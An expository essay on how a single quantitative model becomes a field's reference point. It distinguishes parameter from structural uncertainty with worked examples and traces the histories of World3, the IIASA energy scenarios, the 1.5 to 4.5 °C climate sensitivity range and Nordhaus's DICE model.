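# How one quantitative model becomes a research community's default reference point

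## What a reference model is, and how parameters differ from structure

A quantitative model is a set of equations, usually written as a computer program, that turns inputs into a number. For example, it might use the price of solar panels and the growth of electricity demand to estimate a country's emissions in ten years. Most research fields use several such models, but in some fields one becomes the reference model, the starting point for nearly all quantitative argument, and researchers describe other estimates by how far they depart from its output. DICE, which combines a simple model of the economy with one of the climate, has had that role in climate economics, and epidemiology and AI forecasting have had reference models of their own.

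### How to recognise one

An outsider can tell that a model has become a reference model by watching how people treat it, without judging whether it is any good. Researchers report their results as "higher than" or "half of" the model's figure, even when their own method has nothing in common with it. Anyone who builds a rival has to explain why its answer differs, while users of the reference model don't. Newcomers copy its default settings and change few of them. Officials cite its number, with or without the range around it. These are all matters of degree. The uneven burden of explanation is probably the most telling sign, because a model could be popular without it.

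Researchers have measured some of this copying in hydrology, the study of water on land. Addor and Melsen (2018), in *Legacy, rather than adequacy, drives the selection of hydrological models*, searched the abstracts of 1,529 papers for seven models that estimate how rainfall becomes river flow. In about 74 per cent of the studies, the first author's institution was enough to predict which model the paper used. Melsen (2022) interviewed fourteen modellers for *It Takes a Village to Run a Model*, and the reason they mentioned most often for doing something a particular way was their colleagues' experience. This is a sensible reason, since a colleague who has run a model for ten years knows where it fails, but it makes a model's popularity weak evidence that it suits the question. Hydrology has several models favoured by different institutes and no single reference model, so these findings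 help explain how a default spreads inside an institute but not how one takes over a discipline.

A community gains a good deal from sharing a model. If two teams run the same equations and get different answers, the difference must come from their inputs, and they can find it quickly. Epstein (2008) argued in *Why Model?* that anyone who imagines how an epidemic will unfold is already running a model, but one whose assumptions nobody can inspect. Writing the model down lets other people replicate the result and see what happens when they change an assumption. Epstein was defending models in general, but the argument is stronger when a whole field shares one, because critics need to learn only one set of equations and their criticism reaches everyone who uses them.

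What a reference model leaves out is harder to see for the people who use it. *Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues, 2020) warns that once one number takes centre stage, other explanations and estimates "can disappear from view". This may be partly due to anchoring, in which a number people have already seen influences their later estimates. Questions that the model has no variable for also tend to drop out of the discussion. Saltelli and colleagues cite a shoreline model that the US Army Corps of Engineers used to support spending on beaches. The analysis could not realistically predict how waves erode a beach, and they argue that a fairer one would have considered the extreme storms that dominate erosion.

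### Parameters, structure and the tests for each

A parameter is a number in a model that a user can change without changing the equations. Structure means the equations and the causal links they express, including whatever they leave out. *The use of mathematical modeling studies for evidence synthesis and guideline development* (Porgo, Norris and colleagues, 2019), a glossary that grew out of a World Health Organization consultation, gives epidemic examples of each. How likely one person is to infect another is a parameter, while whether people in the model meet at random or in a more realistic pattern is part of its structure.

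Energy modellers make the same distinction. The review *The state of macro-energy systems research* treats the cost of a solar panel as a parameter and the form of a person's utility function, the equation that relates what people consume to how well off they are, as structure. In *Policy Robustness & Uncertainty in Model-based Decision Support for the Energy Transition*, Burton, Nijsse and Salter (2025) describe their model of the electricity sector, in which investors compare what each technology costs over its lifetime. Other models have investors maximise expected profit, which probably makes wind and solar power less attractive to cautious investors. This difference is structural because changing a parameter, such as the price of a panel, cannot turn one kind of model into the other.

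An objection to a model is structural if no choice of parameter values within the existing equations would answer it. "Investors follow profits, and you have them following costs" is a structural objection, whereas "Your solar panels are too expensive" is an objection to a parameter.

Sensitivity analysis means rerunning a model with different inputs to see how much the output changes. A limited analysis changes a few inputs slightly from their defaults, while a global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together across their full ranges. Burton and colleagues observe that sensitivity analysis and the related method of scenario analysis are the main tools for studying uncertainty in climate policy models, and that both mostly test parameters. This is partly because entering a new value takes seconds, whereas testing a new structure may mean writing a second model, and models with different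 structures are hard to compare.

Saltelli and colleagues want a global analysis to vary the equations as well as the parameters. Three of them took part in such an analysis of how much land farmers will irrigate in future. When it included uncertainty about population growth, the spread of irrigation and the mathematical relationship between the two, the estimates varied more than fivefold.

A wide range from a sensitivity analysis does not guarantee good calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. A forecaster who gives many events a 70 per cent chance is well calibrated if about 70 per cent of them occur. Weather forecasters can check their calibration against millions of past forecasts. Users of a model that predicts one event decades away have almost nothing to check, and the model's range has no probability until somebody assigns one. Statisticians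 also often use "calibration" to mean fitting, the adjustment of a model's parameters until its output matches data.

### A worked example

Suppose a quantity stands at 100 and has been doubling about once a year, and somebody wants to know when it will reach 10,000. The obvious model has one equation, steady doubling, and one parameter, the doubling time. A hundredfold rise takes 6.64 doublings, so the answer is about 6.6 years. The analyst is unsure of the doubling time, so they try values from 0.8 to 1.25 years and report a range of 5.3 to 8.3 years. This range reflects uncertainty about the doubling time, but not about whether the doubling will stay steady.

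Now suppose that growth in fact levels off at 5,000, so the quantity never reaches the threshold. No test of the doubling time would have shown this, because a quantity that keeps doubling eventually passes any threshold, however slowly it grows.

New data may not help much either if the analyst keeps the same equation. The table compares steady doubling with a logistic curve, the standard equation for growth that slows as it nears a ceiling. Both start at 100 with the same underlying growth rate. In the last two columns, an analyst who assumes steady doubling fits the doubling time to the logistic figures by comparing the latest value with the first, then calculates a new date.

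| Years elapsed | Steady doubling | Levelling off at 5,000 | Fitted doubling time (years) | Forecast for reaching 10,000 (years from start) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 377 | 1.04 | 6.9 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 1,231 | 1.10 | 7.3 |
| 6 | 6,400 | 2,832 | 1.24 | 8.3 |

After six years the steady-doubling model is wrong by more than a factor of two, yet the fitted doubling time is still within the range the analyst tested at the start. The forecast has slipped by more than a year and a half from the original 6.6 years, but each slip looked like a small correction to a parameter. Someone who compared each year with the year before would see the problem sooner, since growth in the sixth year is only 43 per cent, but taking that seriously would mean doubting the equation itself.

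### When structure can be rewritten as a parameter

The line between parameters and structure is sometimes unclear. In the steady-doubling model, the growth rate is a constant, *r*. It could instead be *r*(1 − *cN*), where *N* is the current size of the quantity and *c* is a new coefficient. If *c* is zero, the model is unchanged. If *c* is 0.0002, growth stops when *N* reaches 5,000. This turns a structural objection into a question about the value of *c*, which an ordinary sensitivity analysis can examine.

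Researchers who model the costs and benefits of medical treatments have a method for turning structural choices into parameters. In *A Framework for Addressing Structural Uncertainty in Decision Models* (2011), Jackson, Bojke and colleagues expand the model until it has parameters for all the structural choices in dispute. Where data exist, they run the model with and without the extra parameter and average the results, giving more weight to the version that predicts the data better. Where none exist, they ask experts for a probability distribution. In *Characterizing Structural Uncertainty in Decision Analytic Models*, Bojke, Claxton and colleagues argue that an uncertainty can inform a decision about whether to fund more research on it only if it appears in the model as a parameter.

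So turning structure into a parameter can be a good answer to an objection, but how good depends on the values people then allow. If *c* is 0.00005, the ceiling is 20,000 and the quantity reaches 10,000 after 7.6 years instead of 6.6. If *c* is 0.0001 or more, it never reaches 10,000. An analyst who lets *c* run only from zero to 0.00005 can truthfully say that the model includes a ceiling and that the ceiling delays the date by a year at most, but that range excludes the possibility the critic raised, that the date may never come.

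The method also works only for omissions that somebody has thought of. Goldstein, Vernon and Cumming (2025), in *Systematic structural discrepancy assessment for computer models*, separate the gap between a model and the world into two parts. Internal discrepancy is the part that experiments on the model can reveal, for instance by letting a supposedly constant parameter drift over time. That experiment would have been useful in the growth example, because a doubling time that can lengthen can imitate a ceiling. External discrepancy is the rest, including processes nobody knew to include, and no number of runs of the model will measure it.

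### The discrepancy term

Statisticians have a standard way of admitting that a model's structure is wrong without having to say how. It comes from Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, where "calibration" means fitting. In the notation of a later lecture, O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, the formula is

*z* = η(*x*, θ) + δ(*x*) + ε

Here *z* is an observation, *x* is the conditions under which it was made, such as the date, and η(*x*, θ) is the model's output under those conditions with its parameters set to θ. Measurement error is ε. The new term, δ(*x*), is the discrepancy that remains between the model and reality even when the parameters have their best values. Kennedy and O'Hagan treat δ as an unknown curve, give it a probability distribution that favours smooth shapes, and estimate it together with the parameters from the data.

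The lecture gives a small example of what happens without δ. A machine turns effort into work. Its true efficiency is 0.65, but friction takes a growing share as the effort rises, and the model, a straight line through zero, leaves friction out. O'Hagan fitted the line to simulated observations. With 11 observations, the estimated efficiency was 0.562 ± 0.029. With 91, it was 0.571 ± 0.012. More data narrowed the uncertainty around a wrong value. Efficiency was the model's only adjustable parameter, so its estimate absorbed the effect of friction. The estimated doubling time compensates for the missing ceiling in the same way.

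Adding the discrepancy term makes the estimate of efficiency much less certain, which is an improvement, although in this example it still misses the true value of 0.65. Predictions within the range of the observations become reliable and improve with more data. Predictions outside that range remain unreliable because the observations hold no information about how δ behaves there. A more basic problem is that for any value of θ, some curve δ will make the sum match reality exactly, so data alone cannot show how much of an error comes from the parameters and how much from the structure. Smyl (2025), in *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation*, makes a similar point about engineering and climate simulations, where errors from the computer's approximations make the sources even harder to separate. O'Hagan concludes that only prior knowledge of the discrepancy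 helps. For the machine, this is the knowledge that friction wastes no work at zero effort and more as the effort grows.

This method works poorly for long-range forecasts, because they all reach beyond the data and forecasters often disagree about the very thing δ represents. A community with a reference model therefore has to settle by argument what it can't settle with statistics. This raises the questions of whether the model's users respond to a critic of its structure by changing the structure or by adjusting a parameter, and whether a habit of adjusting parameters makes the community's forecasts worse. It need not, if the new parameter can take the values the critic had in mind.

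## 1972 to 1998: a world model, an energy model and the climate sensitivity range

In March 1972 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published *The Limits to Growth*, a short book warning that population and industry would collapse within a century if they kept growing as before. The warning was based on World3, a computer model of the world from 1900 to 2100. Critics soon attacked the model's parameters and structure, some by running it themselves.

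### World3 and *Models of Doom*

World3 grew out of the work of Jay Forrester, an MIT engineer who had used ideas from automatic control to model companies and then cities. According to Hecox's *Limits to Growth Revisited* (1976), Forrester addressed the Club of Rome, an international group worried about the world's combined problems, in June 1970 and had a working world model within weeks. The Club then set up a $250,000 research programme, with money from the Volkswagen Foundation, in which Forrester's colleague Dennis Meadows and an international team extended the model.

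The model has five sectors: population, agriculture, industry, nonrenewable resources and pollution. Hayes (2012), in *Computation and the Human Predicament*, translated its roughly 150 equations into a modern programming language to see how they fit together. Twelve of them track stocks such as people, farmland and factories, and 21 set the rates at which the stocks rise and fall. The rest carry influences from one part of the model to another. Some of the resulting loops reinforce growth, since factories make equipment for more factories and more people have more children. Others hold it back. As resources run down, industry has to spend more of its capital on extracting them, and pollution eventually reduces harvests and shortens lives. These limits take effect late, so the simulated world tends to grow past what it can sustain and then collapse.

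In the standard run, which uses the default values, resources run out by the middle of the 21st century, and industry, food and population fall. With the initial resources doubled, industry grows larger and a pollution crisis causes a harsher collapse.

Even without pollution, a bigger stock buys little time if use keeps growing. Suppose a resource would last *S* years at today's rate of use, but use grows at a rate *g*. It then lasts

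*T* = ln(1 + *gS*) / *g*

years. With *S* = 250 and growth of 4 per cent a year, that is 60 years, and doubling the stock extends it only to 76. Now suppose that technology also cuts the resource needed per unit of output by 4 per cent every year. The cuts cancel the growth, and the original stock lasts the full 250 years. If the cut is 5 per cent a year, the stock never runs out, because all future use adds up to only 100 years' worth at today's rate. The formula is far simpler than World3, but it shows how much depends on whether technology improves once or keeps improving.

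*The Limits to Growth* did include runs with better technology, but mostly as one-off gains, such as cutting pollution per unit of output to a quarter. The longest rebuttal came from the Science Policy Research Unit at the University of Sussex. In *Models of Doom* (1973), Cole and colleagues reran the model with continuing yearly improvements in finding and recycling resources and in controlling pollution, which postponed the collapse indefinitely. They treated the rate of continuing progress as a parameter that the MIT team had in effect set to zero, and tried other values.

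Other objections concerned World3's structure. The model has no prices, so scarcity does not prompt anyone to save a material or replace it with another. As Hayes explains, it also lumps coal, iron, diamonds and building stone into one generic resource, and uses global averages that hide the difference between rich and poor countries. The economist William Nordhaus, who later built DICE, wrote one of the harshest reviews. The complaint about averages led Mihajlo Mesarovic and Eduard Pestel to divide a later Club of Rome model into regions.

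Some of the structural choices were much harder to notice. Life expectancy in World3 depends on food, health services, pollution and crowding, and the team multiplied the four effects instead of adding them. If health services fell to zero, a sum would lose one term, but a product would drive life expectancy to zero. The program avoids this by keeping life expectancy between 20 and 80 years. Hayes doesn't think either multiplying or adding is the correct rule. He found many such decisions in the equations, and a reader of the book would have known about few of them.

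*Models of Doom* included a reply from the MIT team, who complained that their critics had offered no alternative model of how growth and resources interact. According to Hecox, Forrester had already asked anyone with a better model to present it in the same detail. The request is reasonable, since Epstein's case for explicit models applies to critics too, but a critic can know that a model omits something important without being able to write the missing equations.

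Neither side changed its position much. The authors repeated their conclusions in new editions in 1992 and 2004, with only subtle changes to the model. Hayes mentions a later comparison by Graham Turner, who found that the model's output closely matched data for 1970 to 2000. That is weak evidence for the collapse, because the standard run shows growth throughout those years, and so would most rival models. The steady-doubling and levelling-off curves in the earlier worked example were also close together at first. World3 became famous, but economists and energy planners did not adopt it as their reference model.

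### The IIASA energy study

In 1981, energy planners got something closer to a shared reference, *Energy in a Finite World*. It was published by the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research centre near Vienna founded by scientific academies from both sides of the Cold War, after more than seven years of work by over 140 scientists. The book contained a High and a Low scenario for energy supply and demand in seven world regions up to 2030. Its main conclusions were that the world should move to coal-based liquid fuels, large solar plants and fast breeder reactors, which produce more nuclear fuel than they consume.

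The scenarios came from three linked models. MEDEE-2 calculated energy demand from assumptions about population, economic growth and lifestyles. MESSAGE found the cheapest way to meet that demand within limits on resources and on how fast each industry could expand, and IMPACT calculated the investment required. The published diagram showed results passing between the models in a loop until they were consistent.

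Bill Keepin came to IIASA in 1981 to study these models. In *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios* (Keepin, 1983), he tried to reproduce their output with a hand calculator, starting with oil in the region that included Western Europe and Japan. The inputs specified three grades of oil at three costs, with a ceiling on how much the region could extract or import each year. He assumed that the region would extract the cheapest grade as fast as the ceiling allowed and then move on to the next. His curve matched the published scenario almost exactly. For coal and gas he only plotted the ceilings, and the models' results coincided with them. The journal version, *A technical appraisal of the IIASA energy scenarios* (Keepin, 1984), concluded that several of the main results were inputs that had passed through the models unchanged.

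The mix of power stations did depend on a calculation, but small changes to the inputs could alter the result. In those inputs, electricity from an ordinary reactor cost $136 per unit until the cheap uranium ran out in 2005, and $146 after that. Electricity from a breeder cost $143. MESSAGE always picks the cheapest option, however small the margin, so from 2005 it built breeders as fast as the limits allowed. When Keepin raised the share of uranium in the cheap category from 1.6 to 8.7 per cent in the Low scenario for Latin America, the breeders never appeared. The study had included a test that doubled the cost of all electricity, but this kept the technologies in the same order of cost and so could not reveal the problem.

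Wolf Häfele, who had led the study, replied with a colleague in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios?* (Häfele and Rogner, 1984). They argued that the models were meant to keep a mass of assumptions consistent across regions, never to forecast anything. They said the hard part had been working out the limits, for example by asking coal experts how much Western Europe could mine, and that once others had done this it was easy to reproduce the answer. They also regarded the tightness of the limits as a finding, since it meant the world had few workable options.

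This is a fair defence of a model used for bookkeeping, and it raises the question of where the limits came from. The study's own report called some of its inputs "guesstimates", and Keepin found little evidence for many of them. He also objected to the model's structure, because he thought a model that always picks the cheapest option was unsuitable for describing the next fifty years. Häfele and Rogner agreed that such a model switches technologies for the slightest advantage, but they considered this a well-known feature.

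Häfele and Rogner had a stronger objection to one of Keepin's parameters. Keepin had reported that nuclear power disappeared from the Low scenario for North America if nuclear costs rose by 16 per cent and the limit on coal by 7 per cent. Häfele and Rogner found that the 7 per cent was a cumulative figure for the whole fifty years, and that by 2030 he had raised the annual limit by almost 40 per cent. When they reran MESSAGE with a true 7 per cent increase, nuclear power remained in the scenario, but its output in 2030 fell from 491 to 160 gigawatts, and output from breeders fell from 301 to 37. Keepin's example was exaggerated, but modest changes in the inputs still removed most of the breeders.

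Brian Wynne, a sociologist of science also at IIASA, wanted to know how such models could have had so much influence. Colleagues had told him that everyone in the field already knew the models did very little. In *Models, Muddles and Megapolicies* (1983), he checked this claim against the study's publications, which described the models as central to the scenarios. He found that Keepin's results had surprised other experts. The publications also described the three models as a loop in which each result automatically corrects the next input. In practice, the analysts changed the inputs by hand and reran the models until they were satisfied.

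Wynne thought the IIASA team had claimed authority for its study both from the openness of a formal model, which anyone can in principle check, and from the judgement of experienced people, which outsiders have to take on trust. The team appealed to openness in public and to judgement when Keepin questioned them, so neither the checks that come with openness nor those that come with a known record of good judgement really applied. Wynne accepted that models always involve judgement, but he objected that readers could not tell which conclusions came from calculation. By then, several major analyses of energy and climate had adopted the study as their starting point.

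The criticism did more damage to the study's reputation than to its method. Schrattenholzer (1992) observed in *The IIASA scenarios of 1981 compared with the IEW results of 1992* that recent articles still cited the two critiques and used the scenarios as a negative example. *Unpacking the modeling process for energy policy making* uses the case to argue for sensitivity auditing, which checks how modellers frame and present their work as well as their numbers. Meanwhile, later versions of MESSAGE supplied scenarios for the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science.

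### A range that stayed the same

In 1998 Wynne returned to the subject of authority in *Anchoring Devices in Science for Policy*, a paper written with Jeroen van der Sluijs, Josée van Eijndhoven and Simon Shackley. It dealt with climate sensitivity, which is how much the Earth's surface eventually warms if carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubles. For almost twenty years, assessments had put this at 1.5 to 4.5 °C.

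The range comes from a 1979 US National Academy of Sciences panel chaired by the meteorologist Jule Charney. The panel started with climate models from two research groups, which gave warming of about 2 to 3.5 °C. It widened this to 1.5 to 4.5 °C, taking 0.5 °C off the lower end to allow for error and adding 1 °C to the upper end, mainly because nobody understood high clouds well. Its most probable value was 3 °C. The range therefore depended from the start on expert judgement applied to model output.

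The climate sensitivity range is hard to narrow for a physical reason. Doubled carbon dioxide traps about 3.9 extra watts of heat per square metre. The Earth warms until it sheds the same amount, so the eventual warming is 3.9 divided by λ, the extra heat lost to space for each degree of warming. If nothing else changed, λ would be about 3.2 and the planet would warm by 1.2 °C. Water vapour, melting ice and clouds lower λ. A λ of 1.3 gives 3 °C of warming, but 1.0 gives 3.9 °C and 1.6 gives 2.4 °C. Small errors in estimating the effect of clouds can therefore cause large errors in the estimated warming, especially at the upper end.

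The table lists the range given at a 1985 conference in Villach, Austria, which helped put climate change on the international agenda, and in the later IPCC reports.

| Assessment | Range (°C) | Central value (°C) | What the range meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charney panel, 1979 | 1.5 to 4.5 | 3 | "Probable error" around the panel's estimate |
| Villach, 1985 | 1.5 to 4.5 | none | Results of the most advanced models; other values possible |
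| IPCC, 1990 and 1995 | 1.5 to 4.5 | 2.5 | Expert judgement about the real climate |
| IPCC, 2001 | 1.5 to 4.5 | none | "Likely", at least a 66 per cent chance |
| IPCC, 2007 | 2 to 4.5 | 3 | "Likely" |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5 to 4.5 | none | "Likely" |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5 to 4 | 3 | "Likely", with 2 to 5 "very likely" (90 per cent) |

Van der Sluijs and his co-authors had only the first three rows to work with, but they could already see that the range had stayed the same while scientists changed what it meant. At Villach it described model results. By 1990 the newest models gave 1.9 to 5.2 °C, but the IPCC kept 1.5 to 4.5 °C as its judgement of the planet's actual sensitivity. The central value moved from 3 to 2.5 °C within that range. A modeller told the researchers that the range had nothing to do with probability and that modellers had refused to assign it one. In 2001 the IPCC assigned it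 a probability of at least 66 per cent. If the Charney panel used "probable error" in its technical sense, meaning an even chance, it had given the same range a probability of only 50 per cent.

### Why the groups kept it

The 1998 paper called the range an anchoring device, meaning a fixed point that several groups can use while each understands it differently. This differs from psychological anchoring, although that may well also affect a panel that starts from its predecessor's range.

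Climate sensitivity worked much like a boundary object, a term the sociologists Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer introduced in 1989. Lahn, in *Boundary Objects*, describes a boundary object as something that lets people with different interests work together without agreeing on precisely what it means. Climate modellers first used sensitivity to compare models. People writing assessments then used it as a short summary of how serious warming might be. In 1995 the IPCC's chairman, Bert Bolin, presented the range to governments at the first UN climate conference as one of his main messages, and policy discussions came to treat sensitivity as a measurable property of the Earth. According to Lahn, this created a demand for scientists to measure it. Each group could use the range for its own purposes as long as the range did not change.

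A stable range was also convenient for everybody. If a panel had raised the upper limit to 5.2 °C in 1990, it would have had to explain to governments why the science seemed more alarming, when the only change was in how several modelling groups represented clouds. Nobody had to conspire to keep the range stable. The 1998 paper describes the result as an implicit social contract between scientists and policy specialists.

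Vagueness was useful elsewhere in climate policy as well. Global warming potentials convert other greenhouse gases into amounts of carbon dioxide, and the result depends heavily on the number of years over which one compares them. The IPCC's first report offered three periods as candidates for discussion, but negotiators soon treated the figures as settled facts. Shackley and Wynne (1997), in *Global Warming Potentials*, argued that this ambiguity was a major reason why the measure survived. By contrast, the "Bali Box", a set of figures in the IPCC's 2007 report for the emission cuts that rich countries would need to make, was a common reference in negotiations only for a time. Lahn reports that it lost its authority after the scientists behind it published matching figures for developing countries, which made its assumptions about fairness visible. The sensitivity range may have lasted partly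 because it did not specify what any country should do.

### Was the range about right?

Later reports support the centre of the 1979 range most strongly. The IPCC's best estimate in 2021 was 3 °C, the same as the Charney panel's, and its likely range lies entirely inside the panel's. The 2021 estimate was also based on better evidence, combining studies of clouds and other processes with the warming measured since the 19th century and evidence from ancient climates. It did not count the models' own sensitivities, which ran from 1.8 to 5.6 °C, as a separate line of evidence. It is hard to see how a social convention could have produced agreement between all these sources, though the researchers did know which answer to expect.

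The ends of the range look more like a convention. If the IPCC had reported the spread of its models, it would have published 1.9 to 5.2 °C in 1990 and 2.0 to 5.1 °C in 2001. Both are close to the "very likely" range of 2021, although a spread of models isn't a probability range. By 2021 the IPCC considered a sensitivity below 1.5 °C virtually impossible, so the lower end of the official range had probably been too low for most of four decades.

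The IPCC changed the range when it thought the evidence required it. In 2007 it raised the lower end to 2 °C, and in 2013 it brought it back to 1.5 °C because the warming measured up to then seemed to point to lower sensitivities. That makes a purely social explanation unlikely, at least after 2001. The return to exactly 1.5 °C may show the influence of the old figure, or only that panels round to the nearest half degree. The central value probably lasted because it was about right, and the ends probably lasted partly because clouds are difficult to model and partly because nobody had enough reason to move them. The 1998 paper is compatible with this, since its explanation of how the range worked between groups does not depend on the range being wrong.

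However, the convention led the summaries to leave out some objections. In *Beyond consensus*, van der Sluijs, van Est and Riphagen (2010) argued that panels seeking consensus drift towards earlier consensus positions and play down dissent, even when policymakers would benefit from hearing it. One of their examples was the structural objection that climate sensitivity may not stay constant over time. Later research found that the strength of the warming depends on which parts of the ocean warm first, so the temperatures measured so far constrain the upper end of the range less than scientists had thought. The 2021 assessment allowed for this when weighing the historical evidence, but still gave a single range for a single quantity. Economists had treated climate sensitivity as a single quantity since the early 1990s, when Nordhaus put it into DICE as one fixed number.

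## 1992 to 2010: how the DICE model became the standard in climate economics

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale University, began building the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy (DICE) in 1989 and published it in 1992. DICE is an integrated assessment model (IAM) that links the economy to the climate, so that production causes warming and warming reduces production. Economists use it to work out how much the world should cut emissions and to estimate the social cost of carbon (SCC), the present value of the harm from one more tonne of carbon dioxide.

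The first DICE results supported very little action. According to Bob Ward of the London School of Economics, writing after Nordhaus won the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, they projected about 3 °C of warming if governments did nothing. The best policy slowed this only slightly, and its benefits exceeded its costs by $199 billion. Nordhaus has revised the model many times since, and his *Revisiting the social cost of carbon* (2017) sets out the equations of the 2016 version.

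### From output to warming

DICE takes its economy from the Ramsey growth model, which most economists learn in graduate school. In each period the world produces output, consumes some of it and invests the rest in things like machines and buildings, which raise output later. Nordhaus added spending on emissions cuts as another way to give up consumption now for more later.

The model moves forward five years at a time. Gross output, *Y*, depends on capital, labour and a level of technology that improves at a rate the modeller chooses. Industrial emissions of carbon dioxide are then

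*E* = σ(1 − μ)*Y*

where σ is emissions per dollar of output without any climate policy, and μ is the share of those emissions that policy removes. In 2015 σ was about 0.35 tonnes per $1,000 and world output was $105 trillion, which gives nearly 37 billion tonnes before any cuts. The model assumes that σ falls by 1.5 per cent a year.

The carbon moves between three reservoirs: the atmosphere, the upper ocean together with living things, and the deep ocean. The amount in the atmosphere, *M*, determines how much extra heat the Earth retains:

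*F* = κ log₂(*M* / *M*₁₇₅₀) + *F*ₒ

*M*₁₇₅₀ is the amount in 1750, κ is the heat that one doubling adds, and *F*ₒ is the effect of everything other than carbon dioxide. Two more equations turn the heat into temperatures, one for the surface and one for the deep ocean, which delays the warming by absorbing heat. Climate sensitivity, 3.1 °C, determines how much the surface eventually warms. In the baseline, which assumes no new climate policy, carbon dioxide rises from 400 parts per million in 2015 to 854 in 2100, and warming rises from 0.85 to 4.3 °C.

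Damages from warming take a share *D* of output, and the cost of cutting emissions takes a share Λ:

*Q* = (1 − *D*)(1 − Λ)*Y*

Each further cut in emissions costs more than the last. In the 1999 version, removing a tenth of emissions at the start of the run cost 0.02 per cent of output, removing half cost 0.7 per cent, and removing all of them cost 3 per cent. People consume or invest the remaining output, *Q*. A program then searches for the savings rates and the values of μ that make people best off over the 500-year run.

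### The damage function

The damage function is the equation that turns warming into lost output. In the 2016 version it is

*D* = 0.00236 *T*²

where *T* is warming in degrees Celsius. At 3 °C the loss is 0.00236 × 9, or 2.1 per cent of output, and at 6 °C it is 0.00236 × 36, or 8.5 per cent. Each further step costs more than the one before. Going from 1 to 1.1 °C costs an extra 0.05 per cent of output, and going from 4 to 4.1 °C costs an extra 0.19 per cent. The curve is smooth and has no threshold at which losses suddenly jump.

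The coefficient depends on a good deal of judgement. Nordhaus and Andrew Moffat surveyed 26 studies of climate damage, kept 16 that had independent estimates, gave nine of them full weight and fitted a curve. Nordhaus then added 25 per cent for what the studies left out, including catastrophes. He also tried an equation with both *T* and *T*² terms, but rejected it because the results were unstable. The coefficient in the 2013 version, 0.00267, relied on an earlier survey that turned out to contain numerical errors. Much of the later argument about DICE was about this equation.

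### Discounting and the SCC

Most of the harm from a tonne emitted today lies decades ahead, so the SCC depends heavily on how much a future loss counts now. DICE measures welfare as

*W* = Σ *L* · *U*(*c*) / (1 + ρ)ᵗ

where *L* is population, *c* is consumption per person, *U* is the utility a person gets from it, and *t* is the number of years from now. The pure rate of time preference, ρ, is the rate at which people's wellbeing counts for less simply because they live later. The shape of *U* depends on η, which measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. (Nordhaus writes it as α.) From these follows the discounting rule

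*r* = ρ + η*g*

where *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person and *r* is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which future goods lose value today. The 2016 version uses ρ = 1.5 per cent and η = 1.45. With growth of 1.9 per cent a year, *r* is 1.5 + 1.45 × 1.9, or about 4.3 per cent.

In the baseline, the average person in 2100 has about five times the income of the average person in 2015. With η at 1.45, an extra dollar for the person in 2100 is worth about as much as 9 cents for the person in 2015. Time preference (ρ) over those 85 years reduces this to about 3 cents. Nordhaus chose ρ and η so that *r* would match the returns investors earn. Other economists, such as Nicholas Stern in his 2006 review for the British government, have set them on ethical grounds.

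To calculate the social cost of carbon, a user runs the baseline, adds a small pulse of emissions in one year and runs the model again. Consumption is slightly lower in the later years of the second run. The user discounts those differences, adds them up and divides by the number of tonnes in the pulse. The result for 2015 is $31 per tonne in 2010 prices, rising by about 3 per cent a year.

A rough calculation gives a similar figure. A trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the Earth by about 0.45 °C. Under the damage function, one extra tonne then does about 19 cents of harm a year at 2015 levels of output and warming. By 2100 the world is richer and hotter, and the same tonne does about $7.40 of harm a year, which discounting reduces to about 22 cents. The discounted harm is roughly 20 to 30 cents in each year from 2015 to 2100, which adds up to a little over $20. Most of the rest comes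 from the years after 2100.

In this example, damages grow at nearly the same rate as they are discounted, so a small change in the discount rate has a large effect. The table shows Nordhaus's SCC for 2015 at four constant discount rates, and the present value of a $100 loss in 2100 at each rate.

| Discount rate (per cent a year) | Value in 2015 of a $100 loss in 2100 | SCC for 2015 (2010 dollars) |
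|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | $12.30 | $128 |
| 3 | $8.10 | $79 |
| 4 | $3.60 | $36 |
| 5 | $1.60 | $20 |

The SCC also determines how much to abate. If cutting one more tonne costs $20 and the tonne would do $31 of harm, the cut is worth making. On the path with the highest welfare, the cost of cutting the last tonne in each period equals the SCC, and a carbon tax at that level would lead emitters to make those cuts.

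### Why other researchers adopted it

The economic half of DICE was familiar to most economists, and the whole model is small enough to learn in a few days. Nordhaus put the code online, and the 1999 version also came as an Excel workbook, so users could change climate sensitivity or the carbon tax by editing a cell. In a commentary for the LSE, Ward attributes the model's wide use to its simplicity and ease of use, and adds that Nordhaus helped other researchers more courteously than some rival modellers did. Nordhaus also kept the model up to date, with major versions in 1994, 1999, 2008, 2010, 2013, 2016 and 2023.

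DICE was convenient for researchers with one new idea, who could add a single feature to the model, compare the results with the original, and have a paper whose contribution was clear to readers. Füssel's 2006 manuscript, *Logical and empirical flaws in applications of simple climate-economy models*, lists 17 studies by other researchers that had used or adapted DICE or its regional version since 1999. They include David Popp's ENTICE, which lets climate policy speed up the invention of cleaner technology, and work by Klaus Keller and colleagues on climate thresholds. Studies like these used DICE as a reference model, and many set out to show that it had left out something important. They also made DICE more central, because readers had to know it to follow the criticism.

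This account rests mostly on the reasons users have given, which are weaker evidence than Addor and Melsen's counts of hydrology papers. It does fit the pattern of reuse, since researchers could hardly have modified the model so often if the code had been private or hard to run.

### Was the simple model transparent?

Füssel found several errors in DICE that had gone unnoticed for years. He wanted to know whether the model was transparent in practice, since people who favour simple models often say they are transparent because one researcher can understand a whole model.

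Nordhaus and his co-author Joseph Boyer released the 1999 version of DICE both as an Excel workbook and as a program in GAMS, a language for optimisation problems, and described the two as identical. In the workbook, the cost of eliminating all emissions rises from 3 per cent of output in 1995 to 11.1 per cent in 2335, but in the GAMS program it falls from 4.5 to 1.5 per cent. When Füssel ran the model, the best policy never cut emissions by more than 11 per cent with the rising costs, but cut them by up to 49 per cent with the falling costs. Two researchers who downloaded different versions of "DICE-99" and made the same change could therefore reach very different conclusions without knowing why.

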